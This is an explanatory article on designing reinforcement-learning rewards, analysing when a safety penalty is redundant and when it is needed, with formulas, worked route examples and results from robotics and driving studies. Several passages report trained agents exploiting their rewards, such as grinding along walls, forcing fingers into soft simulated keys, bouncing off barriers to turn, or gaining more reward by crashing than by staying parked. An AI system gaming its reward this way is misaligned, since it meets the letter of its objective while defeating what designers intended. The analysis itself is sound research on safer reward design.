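# When a safety penalty in a training reward is redundant and when it is needed

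## What a reward term is and what makes one redundant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. Designers write the rule that produces this number. Often the rule has two parts. One adds to the reward when the program completes a task, and the other, the safety penalty, subtracts from it whenever an unsafe event occurs, such as a robot arm striking an obstacle. The penalty is redundant if the trained system would behave the same without it. This is sometimes the case because hitting things already slows the robot down or ends the attempt. In another environment, removing the same penalty produces a robot that hits things. Whether a penalty is redundant therefore depends on the environment and the training method as well as the reward.

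### The basic vocabulary

The agent is the program that learns. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the environment as everything the agent interacts with. At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot arm, the positions of the arm, the goal and the obstacles), the agent takes an action (move the hand a few centimetres to the left), and a new state follows. The dynamics are the rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The dynamics, not the reward, determine whether a collision stops the arm, ends the attempt or has no effect.

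A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for every state it gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. Following a policy yields a sequence of rewards, and the return is their sum, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 10 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 3.7 to the return if $\gamma = 0.99$ and practically nothing if $\gamma = 0.8$. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes agents as more far-sighted when the factor is closer to 1.

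The dynamics, and often the policy too, are random, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A policy that arrives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

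A best policy (called an "optimal policy" in the literature) is one with the highest expected return under a given reward and environment, and there may be several. A learned policy is the one a training run produces. It may not be a best policy, because training can stop early or get stuck.

With these terms, a reward with a safety penalty looks like this:

$$R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{task}}(s,a,s') - w \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{unsafe event}]$$

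Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. $R_{\text{task}}$ is the part of the reward for doing the task. The bold 1 is an indicator that equals 1 on steps where the unsafe event occurs and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the penalty weight. In practice, rewards have more terms. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trains a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars, using a reward with eight terms. These include a bonus of 5 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.05 for every step, and a collision penalty of 0.2 for every step inside a pillar (in this simulator the hand can pass through the pillars). The collision penalty for one step inside a pillar therefore equals the step penalty for four extra steps around the pillars.

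A related approach, the constrained Markov decision process, leaves the indicator out of the reward and puts a ceiling on its expected total, so the designer chooses the ceiling instead of $w$. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics.

### What has to stay the same

Someone who claims that a penalty can go "without changing behaviour" may mean any of these:

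- The best policies are the same with and without the penalty.
- Training produces a policy that acts the same in the situations met in training.
- The policy acts the same in the situations met in use.

Whether two rewards have the same best policies is a mathematical question that doesn't depend on any training run. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for a given environment, the full set of best policies determines the reward only up to certain transformations. Many different rewards can therefore share the same best policies. If the environment's dynamics change, however, two rewards that shared the same best policies may no longer do so.

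The car example shows that an agent can learn different policies under two rewards that have the same best policy. Suppose a designer deletes the crash penalty, so that a crash has a return of 0 instead of −50. If the agent can drive safely, safe driving is still the best policy, with a return of 10. But a beginner that crashes on half its trips has an expected return of −20 with the penalty and 5 without it, so parking is better than driving only when the penalty is present. With the penalty, an agent that settles early on the better of these two options may never find out that it could have learned to drive. Muslimani and colleagues note that rewards with the same best policy can rank all other behaviour differently. These rankings affect learning because an agent in training spends most of its time on that other behaviour.

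In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World*, Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which a penalty sped up learning. They trained a robot hand in simulation with a reward that included 0.5 for every step without forbidden contact, meaning any contact other than between fingertips and piano. Each step with forbidden contact therefore lost the agent 0.5. They then trained again without this term. Both hands ended with the same score for pressing the right keys, but the hand without the term caught up only about two-thirds of the way through training, so stopping both runs halfway would have left it the worse player. It took much longer to learn to use its fingertips properly because it could exploit the soft simulated physics by forcing them into the piano. Zeulner and colleagues conclude that the term does not affect the best policy. That seems plausible from the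 curves, but they compared key-press scores and did not count collisions, so they could have missed a difference in contacts.

In Hao's robot arm experiment, policies trained with and without a safety penalty performed about equally well under training conditions but very differently when the obstacles changed. One of the eight reward terms penalises the hand for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. Hao trained 30 policies with this term and 30 without it, keeping the collision penalty for both groups. (The second group also lacked a penalty on raising the hand above the pillars, but that penalty was never triggered.) On pillars of the training size, a radius of 30 millimetres, the first group reached the goal without a collision in 94.3% of attempts and the second in 92.5%, a difference well within chance (p = 0.44), so the proximity term is redundant by that measure. When Hao widened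 the pillars to a radius of 55 millimetres and ran the same policies with no further training, the rates were 89.4% with the term and 9.5% without it.

The policies receive no information about the pillars, so each follows the same path whatever the pillars' size. The hand passed the pillar surface at an average distance of 47.9 millimetres with the proximity term and 9.6 millimetres without it. A pillar that grows by 25 millimetres closes the smaller gap and leaves about half of the larger one. The two groups already moved differently in training, but the success rate was too coarse to show it. Anyone who calls a term redundant should state which behaviour they compared and in which environment.

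### Why the reward alone does not settle it

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues use "learning context" to mean a training algorithm, its settings, and the environment without its reward. They tested how much a reward's usefulness depends on this context in a small grid world where the agent has to eat, but can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, which left 5,196 candidates after they removed the plainly wrong ones. They trained agents on the candidates while varying the discount factor, the learning rate (how strongly each new experience changes the policy) and the algorithm. The rankings of rewards under different variations were largely uncorrelated, and some rewards did well in one context but badly in another.

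That is strong evidence about the training method. It concerns whole rewards in a toy problem, and the effect of a single penalty term may well vary less, but a finding that removing a penalty changed nothing still depends on the algorithm and its settings.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows how the environment can matter, using a reward that a program had inferred from data in a small grid world. The inferred reward closely matched the true one there, though it worked by a different rule. In a second grid world, it would have led an agent to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of zero. A missing penalty can likewise go unnoticed until the environment changes. If a box sits on the shorter of an agent's two routes to its goal, the agent may need no penalty for hitting the box when it blocks the route, but may need a substantial one when it gives way.

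### Why anyone would remove a penalty

The designer has to choose a weight for every reward term. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They also asked 30 experts to write a reward for the eating-and-drinking grid world, and 53% wrote one that failed to encode the task.

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) describe the temptation to remove the collision penalty for simulated pedestrians, but their results count against doing so. They call the usual reward weights "largely arbitrary". A collision already knocks a pedestrian off course, so a sufficiently capable agent should learn to avoid collisions without a penalty, at least as far as efficient walking requires. But when 12 agents crossed a circle, they reached their destinations most reliably with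 a penalty of around 0.05, and did worse with penalties well below or above that. The argument for removing the penalty may still be right about the best policies, but it did not describe what the training runs produced.

Large penalties can also make agents stop moving toward their goals. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues raised the collision penalty to 20 in a crowded crossing, most of the agents stayed where they were. In *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020), an agent with a collision penalty and no bonus for exploring ended up spinning in place. Mani and colleagues describe a grid-world agent that has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. Early penalties led it to rate every cell as dangerous, so it oscillated between two or three cells near the start and did not reliably reach the goal.

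On the island, stepping into the water also ends the episode, and the agent receives a positive reward only at the goal. Entering the water therefore already forfeits the goal reward. The best policies would avoid the water even without a penalty, so on this reasoning the penalty is redundant for them. It seems to have harmed the learned policy, but Mani and colleagues report no run without the penalty that would confirm this. They addressed the problem by giving the agent its distance from the nearest water, which let it tell risky cells from safe ones and reach the goal with the penalty still in force.

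Learning speed is a weak reason to leave out a penalty, because the evidence that penalties slow learning is mixed. *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers some evidence that a penalty gets in the way early on. It compared a robot trained in a single stage with collision penalties against one whose training separated exploration from safety. The first managed 1 collision-free success in 15 real-world trials and the second managed 4 in 15, but there were too few trials to rule out chance. The piano hand, however, learned faster with its contact term. Hao's arm also learned faster with the proximity term, and its typical run stopped colliding at least eight times sooner. A penalty seems to speed learning when it steers the agent away from a dead end, and to slow it when the way to the goal runs close to the danger.

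### Why anyone would keep one

A common argument for explicit penalties is that withholding a reward is too weak a deterrent. In *Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Pula, Kumar and colleagues (2025) imagine a self-driving car that earns 10 points for reaching its destination and 5 for stopping at a red light. They argue that the car may still run the light if that opens a shortcut, so the designer should subtract 20 points for running it. They do not test this claim, and it does not hold in general. A car that runs the light already forfeits 5 points, and whether that is enough to deter it depends on how much the shortcut is worth, which varies with the roads.

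The better reason is that a penalty can protect the agent in conditions that training did not contain. In *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023), a ship-steering agent trained alongside a safety filter, a separate program that prevents collisions. No collision could happen, so the collision penalty never applied, and deleting it would not have changed the agent's rewards. In later tests with the filter off, in 100 randomised environments with fixed obstacles, agents trained with no working penalty avoided collisions in 23% of episodes, compared with 94% for agents trained with a penalty for triggering the filter.

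The ship example also shows a limit to the argument for keeping a penalty. The filter penalty protected the ship because it applied during training and changed what the agent learned. A collision penalty that never applies during training does not affect the learned policy, just as a penalty for stepping on lava has no effect when the training maps contain no lava. Keeping such a penalty helps only if someone later reuses the reward to train or plan in an environment where the penalized event can happen.

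A heavier penalty on the unsafe event does not necessarily create a margin of safety either. Hao raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10 in the reward without the proximity term. With the widest pillars, 8.8% of attempts reached the goal without a collision at a penalty of 5 and 18.0% at a penalty of 10, compared with 89.4% for the policies with the proximity term and the original penalty of 0.2. A collision penalty of any weight is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so a path that passes just outside the surface incurs no penalty and takes fewer steps than a wider one.

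## Costs the training environment already puts on the unsafe act

A robot that hits a box may lose two seconds, or the rest of its attempt, even without a safety penalty. The environment cost of an unsafe act is the task reward the agent loses through such consequences. To estimate it, a designer sets the penalty weight $w$ to zero and works out how the return changes when the agent commits the act. If this loss exceeds what the agent gains by acting unsafely, for example from a shorter route, the best policies avoid the act without a penalty.

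Four features of an environment can make a penalty redundant:

- The unsafe act wastes time.
- It ends the episode, so the agent loses the reward it would have earned later.
- A physical barrier or a safety filter prevents it, so the penalty never applies.
- No good route passes near the obstacle, so the agent has nothing to gain from the act.

Other terms in the reward can also penalise the same event. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both terms penalise damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers harm to other people, so removing it would leave that harm unpenalised.

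### Lost time

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and each step costs 1. A detour around an obstacle takes 10 steps. A shortcut takes 6 steps, but the agent hits the obstacle on the way, which delays it by $d$ steps, and the designer subtracts $w$ once for the hit. Both routes lead to the same goal, so the goal reward cancels out. Without discounting, the detour is better when

$$6 + d + w > 10.$$

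The threshold weight, the smallest penalty weight at which some best policy avoids the unsafe act, is therefore $\max(0,\ 4 - d)$, where 4 is the number of steps the shortcut saves and $d$ is the environment cost of the hit.

| Delay $d$ | Cost of the shortcut with no penalty | Penalty that makes the detour strictly better |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | none needed |
| 4 | 10 | anything above 0 |
| 1 | 7 | above 3 |
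| 0 | 6 | above 4 |

With $d = 6$, the detour is the best route at any $w \geq 0$, so deleting the penalty doesn't change the best route. With $d = 1$, deleting a penalty of 5 makes the shortcut the best route. With $d = 4$ and no penalty, the two routes tie, and a training run could settle on the unsafe one without losing any return. Any positive penalty breaks the tie, so a designer who calculates a threshold of zero should check for a tie before deleting the term. The calculation holds only for the training environment's $d$, which would be lower if the obstacle were lighter in deployment.

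Many rewards apply a penalty at every step of contact instead of once per hit. With $d = 2$, a single penalty has to exceed 2, but a penalty on each of the two steps only has to exceed 1.

In Hao's simulation, the robot's hand can pass through the pillars, so $d = 0$. The episode also continues after a collision, so without the penalty terms the robot would not earn more reward by going around a pillar in its way.

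The delay can be negative. If an agent bounces off an obstacle in a way that saves it one step, then $d = -1$ and the penalty has to exceed 5. This seems to happen in racing games. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes a Gran Turismo 7 agent trained with a penalty meant to stop it from using collisions with barriers to change direction quickly.

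The sign of $d$ can be hard to guess, as an earlier Gran Turismo agent shows. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) rewarded a car for its progress along the track. Without a penalty for hitting walls, the learned policies did not brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls, even though hitting a wall slows the car.

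Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to discounting. Braking loses progress immediately and gains it back later, when it counts for less. Suppose that braking for a curve loses 5 metres of progress now and gains 6 metres 50 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the later gain is worth only 2.2 metres, so the agent does better not to brake. With a factor of 0.999, it is worth 5.7 metres, so the agent does better to brake. In the same environment, the agent's discount factor therefore determines whether the progress it would lose later is enough to make it brake.

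*Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same penalty but justifies it differently, by saying that hitting a wall can be a more efficient way to save time. A higher discount factor could replace the penalty if hitting the wall only looks attractive because of discounting, but if it really is faster, the penalty is needed at any discount factor.

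The form of the penalty mattered too. When Fuchs and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount for wall contact, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still, depending on the amount. They settled on a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed, which roughly follows the energy of the impact. With this penalty, the agent beat the fastest lap set by any of more than 50,000 human players on the main test track.

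### Ended episodes

In many simulators a collision ends the episode. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training cars to drive fast without resets, shows what this does to the learning rule in Q-learning, a common training method. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate toward a target:

$$y = r + \gamma (1 - c) \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

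Here $r$ is the reward for the step, and $c$ is 1 if the step caused a collision and 0 otherwise. The target normally includes the discounted value of the best next action, but after a collision $1 - c$ is zero and only $r$ remains. The agent therefore loses credit for everything it could have earned later, even if $r$ includes no collision penalty.

To see when this is enough, take the two routes again and remove the delay. The shortcut now ends in a crash at its last cell with probability $p$, and reaching the goal pays $G$. The detour has a return of $G - 10$. The shortcut has an expected return of $(1-p)G - 6 - pw$, because the agent always spends 6 steps, and a crash costs it both the goal reward and the penalty. The detour is better when

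$$p(G + w) > 4.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $G = 100$, the left side is already 10 at $w = 0$, so no penalty is needed. With $G = 20$, it is only 2, so $w$ has to exceed 20. The goal reward therefore helps deter the unsafe act, and scaling it down can make a redundant safety penalty necessary.

Solving for the weight gives a threshold of $\max(0,\ 4/p - G)$, which rises as crashes become rarer. With $G = 20$, a 10% crash risk calls for a penalty above 20, and a 1% risk calls for one above 380. A rare crash lowers a route's average return only slightly, so the penalty must be large to outweigh the four saved steps. Knox and colleagues note that as a driving agent improves and crashes less often, the collision weight generally has to increase to keep discouraging the remaining collisions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large a terminal penalty has to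 be for safe actions to score higher than unsafe ones regardless of the task's rewards.

The timing of the crash also matters, because ending an episode spares the agent any later negative rewards. If the crash happens in the first cell of the shortcut instead of the last, the agent avoids five steps, and the condition becomes $p(G - 5 + w) > 4$. If the goal reward is small enough, crashing is better than reaching the goal. With $G = 3$, the detour has a return of −7 and a run through the shortcut without a crash has a return of −3, so an agent that can crash on its first step for −1 should do so. Ending the episode deters an unsafe act only if the agent expects a positive return from continuing.

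These sums describe the best policies, and a learned policy can behave quite differently. In preliminary runs, Hao ended the episode whenever the robot hand entered a pillar. Policies trained without the proximity term then ended up with a 100% collision rate, so Hao made collisions non-terminal in the main experiment. The policies may have failed because an agent that always crashes before the goal never receives the goal reward, and so has no estimate of the reward it loses by crashing.

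A designer also has to check what "ending the episode" means in the code. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate three things that most robot navigation systems combine: the collision penalty, the terminal flag that removes later reward from the learning target, and the reset that moves the robot to a new scene. They kept the penalty and the flag for every collision, but reset the scene only after a set number of collisions. A robot trained this way can hit a wall and keep driving, but its learning target still leaves out any reward after the collision, so someone who watched only the simulation would wrongly conclude that the robot forfeits nothing by colliding.

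With a reset after every second collision, the success rate after training rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unseen one, averaged over 10 training runs. Any collision during these tests counted as failure. The gains are modest, but they suggest that designers can let the agent practise in difficult spots while still making it forfeit reward for collisions.

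Wang and colleagues reward the robot with 10 for reaching the goal and subtract 10 for a collision. If we ignore discounting and the smaller reward for progress, a robot that crashes just short of the goal loses 20 with the penalty and 10 without it. In the two-route example, this corresponds to $w = G$, so removing the penalty halves the loss from a crash. That changes the best policy only if the gain from taking the risk lies between $pG$ and $2pG$.

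Driving studies often both penalise a collision and end the episode when one happens. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its tables list 72 papers that penalise collisions and 58 that end the episode at a collision, and 47 do both. It is unknown how many of those 47 have a redundant penalty, because that depends on the size of the other rewards and on the roads.

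Published papers often leave out details needed for the calculation. Of the 10 driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. They got the details of the other nine by writing to the researchers.

With those details they compared two imaginary trips, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when a reward is based on progress, because a car that crashes halfway forfeits only the second half of the progress reward, while a parked car gets none. The forfeited reward can therefore be large enough to make a safe trip better than a risky one but too small to make the agent stay parked when no safe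 trip is available.

Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward than driving. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States would score at least as well by driving as by staying parked, though one of the rewards was written for a racing game. They suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves, so that a heavy penalty doesn't teach the agent to stay parked early in training.

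### Prevented acts and obstacles off the route

If the environment prevents the unsafe event entirely, as the safety filter did for the ship-steering agent, removing the penalty doesn't change training, whatever the penalty's weight. This is the easiest case to verify, because the designer only has to check that the penalty never applied during training, including the early phase when the agent was still clumsy.

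An agent can avoid every collision penalty without having learned to be safe. Suppose a filter on the shortcut steers the agent around the obstacle, adding one step. The shortcut then takes 7 steps and the detour 10, so the best policy is to head for the obstacle every time and rely on the filter. Even a very large collision penalty can't change that policy, because no collision occurs. A penalty for triggering the filter can change it if the penalty exceeds 3, the number of steps the shortcut saves.

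A physical barrier that the agent can touch works differently from a filter. A robot can't drive through a solid wall, but it can still hit the wall and receive a collision penalty. Contact may also delay the robot. Wang and colleagues describe robots that get stuck against an obstacle and collide with it repeatedly while making nearly the same movement. In the two-route calculation, being stuck is a large $d$. A designer therefore has to know whether the penalty is for the attempt, the contact or the damage, since a barrier may rule out only one of these.

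The remaining possibility is that the agent has nothing to gain from the unsafe act. If the route past the obstacle takes 12 steps and the clear route takes 10, the best policy takes the clear route even when hitting the obstacle costs nothing at all. In general, when a safe route takes $L_{\text{safe}}$ steps and an unsafe one takes $L_{\text{unsafe}}$ steps before any delay, the threshold weight is

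$$\max(0,\ L_{\text{safe}} - L_{\text{unsafe}} - d).$$

The threshold is zero here because the map has a clear route, and a new wall across that route could change it. The penalty may also affect training, because an agent that starts by moving at random will sometimes run into the obstacle.

### CaRL: a driving system that relies on ended episodes

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a driving system around the idea that losing future reward can do most of the work of a safety penalty. Its reward at each step is

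$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - T.$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step, so it adds up to 100 points over a full route. The factors $p_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce this reward for lesser faults. For example, the reward falls steadily to zero as the car goes from 0 to 8 km/h over the speed limit. The episode ends if the car commits a major infraction, which means colliding, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds. $T$ is an explicit terminal penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for the other major infractions.

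Jaeger and colleagues argue that ending the episode makes a major infraction suboptimal because the car can collect no further reward. They use the penalty $T$ to rank some infractions as worse than others, and they keep it small so that a policy that crashes often early in training still gains reward by driving.

They compared this reward with that of Roach, an earlier driving system whose reward adds separate terms for speed, position and direction. They trained with each reward at two mini-batch sizes (the number of recorded steps per update). The scores below are Driving Scores, which start from the percentage of the route completed and fall with every infraction. Each is an average over five training runs, with the standard deviation.

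| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The simpler reward was worse with small batches and far better with large ones. With the Roach reward and large batches, the car settled into not driving on many routes, which still earned it the rewards for position and direction. Large batches make it practical to train on much more data. When Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million recorded steps, CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64. Roach, with its original settings, scored 22 on the same benchmark and hit other vehicles almost seven times as often as CaRL. A hand-written, rule-based system that receives extra information about the test scenarios scored 73.

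This is good evidence that a reward with few explicit penalties can produce a competent driver. We can't tell from it whether the collision penalty of 1 is redundant, because the comparisons replace the whole reward rather than that term alone. But we can roughly estimate how much the term adds from the published settings. CaRL trains on 1 km routes with 10 steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, and the finished system averages 16.4 km/h in tests. At that speed it completes about 0.046% of a route per step. Far from the end of a route, its discounted future reward is about 0.046 / (1 − 0.99), or 4.6 points, if it commits no lesser faults. A crash therefore loses the system about 4.6 points of future reward and incurs a 1-point penalty. Without discounting, a crash at the start would forfeit all 100 points, so the penalty would hardly matter.

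The explicit penalty matters more when the car has to wait. At a red light with 30 seconds left to run, the future reward is 300 steps away and worth only about 0.2 points. Running the light ends the episode, so the car loses those 0.2 points and also receives the penalty of 1. Without the penalty, the best policy would still wait, but the advantage of waiting would be so small that a learned policy could easily miss it. At red lights, $T$ may therefore be redundant for the best policy but still useful in training.

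CaRL's reward also fails the parked-car test of Knox and colleagues. Ignoring discounting, a car that crashes halfway along the route gets a return of 50 − 1 = 49, while a car that never moves gets 0. This follows from keeping $T$ small. It does no harm when the car can finish the route safely for 100 points, but it would be a problem if the same reward had to teach a car when not to set off.

Jaeger and colleagues also trained a second version in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, in which every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier. After finishing, the car has no route reward left to lose by crashing. The agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. To fix this, the researchers scaled the original reward down to 40% and gave the car 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps it survived. A car that crashes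 with five seconds left then loses 20 points of bonus, before discounting, whether or not it has finished the route.

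## The smallest penalty that changes the best policy

The two-route formulas compare one safe route with one unsafe route. But most environments allow many unsafe policies, and the threshold weight depends on the one that gains the most task reward per unsafe event.

### Computing the threshold weight

For a policy $\pi$, let $T(\pi)$ be the expected task return and $U(\pi)$ the expected number of unsafe events, with the same discounting. Under penalty weight $w$, the policy has an expected return of $T(\pi) - wU(\pi)$. Let $T_{\text{safe}}$ be the highest task return that any policy can reach without unsafe events. The best safe policy is at least as good as every unsafe one when $w$ is at least

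$$w^* = \max\left(0,\ \max_{\pi:\,U(\pi)>0} \frac{T(\pi) - T_{\text{safe}}}{U(\pi)}\right).$$

The fraction is the task reward that an unsafe policy gains per unsafe event. For a shortcut with one hit, it equals $4 - d$, and for a shortcut that ends in a crash with probability $p$, it equals $4/p - G$, as before.

A third route shows why the designer has to check every unsafe policy and not just the fastest. Suppose the hit on the shortcut causes a delay of 1, so the shortcut takes 7 steps in total. A narrow route takes 9 steps and carries a 10% chance of a touch that causes no delay. Leaving out the goal reward, the returns are:

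| Route | Expected hits | Return at $w=0$ | Return at $w=5$ | Return at $w=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Narrow route | 0.1 | −9 | −9.5 | −10.2 |
| Shortcut | 1 | −7 | −12 | −19 |

A penalty above 3 makes the detour better than the shortcut. But the narrow route saves one step over the detour and causes an average of 0.1 hits, which is 10 steps saved per hit, so the detour is the best policy only if the penalty is above 10. With a penalty of 5, the best policy is to take the narrow route, which makes hits occasional instead of certain but doesn't eliminate them.

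If the environment is small and the designer knows its dynamics, they can compute the best policy for any weight. The expected number of unsafe events under the best policy never rises as the weight rises, so the designer can try weights of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on until the best policy is safe, then narrow down the threshold. If no policy avoids the unsafe event with certainty, the designer compares each policy with the one that has the fewest unsafe events, and divides the gain in task reward by the number of extra events.

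### Setting a limit instead of a weight

In the constrained formulation, the designer chooses a limit $b$ on the expected number of unsafe events and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ T(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\pi) \le b.$$

The standard method puts a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on unsafe events and finds the best return at that price:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi\ \big[\,T(\pi) - \lambda\,(U(\pi) - b)\,\big].$$

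For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is constant, so this is the same problem as finding the best policy with penalty weight $\lambda$. The dual variable of the limit is the value of $\lambda$ that minimizes $g$. It equals the task reward the agent would gain per additional unsafe event if the designer loosened the limit slightly. If the best policy for the task alone already stays within the limit, the limit does not bind. Loosening it would gain nothing, so the dual variable is zero.

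In the example with only the detour and the shortcut, an agent that takes the shortcut with probability $q$ has a task return of $-10 + (4-d)q$ and $q$ expected hits. This gives

$$g(\lambda) = -10 + \lambda b + \max(0,\ 4 - d - \lambda).$$

If $d$ is below 4 and $b$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, $g$ falls until $\lambda = 4 - d$ and rises after that. The optimal multiplier for the limit is therefore $4 - d$, the same as the threshold weight. If $d$ is 4 or more, $g$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$.

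When the designer allows no hits, $b = 0$ and the term $\lambda b$ disappears. The function $g$ is then flat from $4 - d$ upward, so any weight above $4 - d$ enforces the ban. A limit of, say, 10% is harder to enforce with a penalty. The best policy always takes the shortcut when the weight is below $4 - d$ and never does when it is above. At exactly $4 - d$, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, so the penalty doesn't steer the agent toward 10%.

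Massiani, Heim and colleagues give a similar example with two actions in *Safe Value Functions* (2021). They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk, because even when the penalty is the correct size, some of the best policies exceed the limit.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, prove that the lowest value of $g$ equals the best task return within the limits. The proof requires a bounded reward and at least one policy that stays within every limit by some margin. A ban on hits fails the second condition because no policy can have fewer than zero hits. The result also assumes that the agent can choose from all possible policies. With a neural network that can only approximate them, the two values may differ by an amount that grows with the approximation error divided by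 $1 - \gamma$. When $\gamma = 0.95$, this division multiplies the error by 20.

The proof leads to a training method that adjusts the weights automatically. The method improves the policy under the current weights, then raises the weight for any limit the policy breaks and lowers the weight for any limit it meets with room to spare, but never below zero. If a weight falls to zero and stays there, the learned policy is meeting that limit without a penalty, which is direct evidence that the penalty is redundant for meeting that limit. But if the limit is collisions on 5% of attempts, the weight can fall to zero while the agent still collides on 4%, and a penalty might have prevented those collisions.

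### One price per obstacle

Paternain and colleagues tested the method on an agent that crosses a square area to a goal past five obstacles. A separate limit for each obstacle required the agent to avoid it with a probability of 99.9%. After 40,000 training iterations, the lowest dual variable was 1.128, for a round red obstacle in the middle of the area, which the agent could easily go around. The highest was 2.835, for a green rectangle near the goal that forced a much larger detour.

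They then removed the obstacles one at a time and retrained the agent. The task reward improved most without the green obstacle and least without the red one, as expected from the dual variables.

They also trained with the same fixed weight for all five obstacles. With a weight of 1.128, the agent did not reach the required safety. With a weight of 2.835 it did, but it earned less task reward than with separate weights. A single collision penalty can therefore be too small for one obstacle and larger than necessary for another in the same environment.

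The measured values are approximations, because the final policy was safer than the limits required. In the exact theory, a limit that the best policy meets with room to spare has a penalty weight of zero.

Obstacles can also rank differently depending on whether we measure the gain from loosening a limit slightly or the gain from removing the obstacle, which lifts the limit completely. In the three-route example, the first small allowance of hits saves 10 steps per hit, but lifting the ban completely saves only 3 steps in total. For another obstacle, a small allowance could save fewer steps per hit even though removal would save more steps in total.

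### When a large enough penalty exists

A designer who wants no failures at all needs to know whether any finite penalty is enough. Massiani and colleagues prove that one is, under these assumptions:

- The dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- The task reward is bounded.
- A failure ends the run. (They note that the result extends to other failures with a larger penalty.)
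- Once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time $T_f$.

Above a certain finite penalty, every best policy avoids failure from every state where this is possible, and earns the highest task return of any safe policy. Larger penalties don't change this, because safe policies never incur them.

For an agent that acts in continuous time and discounts a reward at time $t$ by $e^{-t/\tau}$, a sufficient penalty is anything above

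$$p^* = (R_U\,\tau - V_{\min})\,e^{T_f/\tau} - R_U\,\tau.$$

$R_U$ is the highest reward rate available once failure is unavoidable. Each state where failure is still avoidable has a best return that a safe policy can earn from it, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest of these returns. The exponential factor accounts for the agent's discounting of the penalty, which arrives up to $T_f$ after the mistake that caused it.

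Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 per second while it falls, and then breaks. At the edge, the safe option is to spend 5 seconds crossing the shelf. With $\tau = 1$ second, their formula gives the following thresholds:

| Duration of the fall | Penalty for breaking must exceed |
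|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.4 |
| 3 seconds | 39 |
| 5 seconds | 295 |

Without discounting, a 1-second fall would need a penalty above 6, the sum of the 5 units lost in crossing and the 1 unit gained in falling. For longer falls, discounting makes the required penalty far larger. The designer can avoid this by penalising the robot when it leaves the shelf instead of when it hits the floor. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier of two such events.

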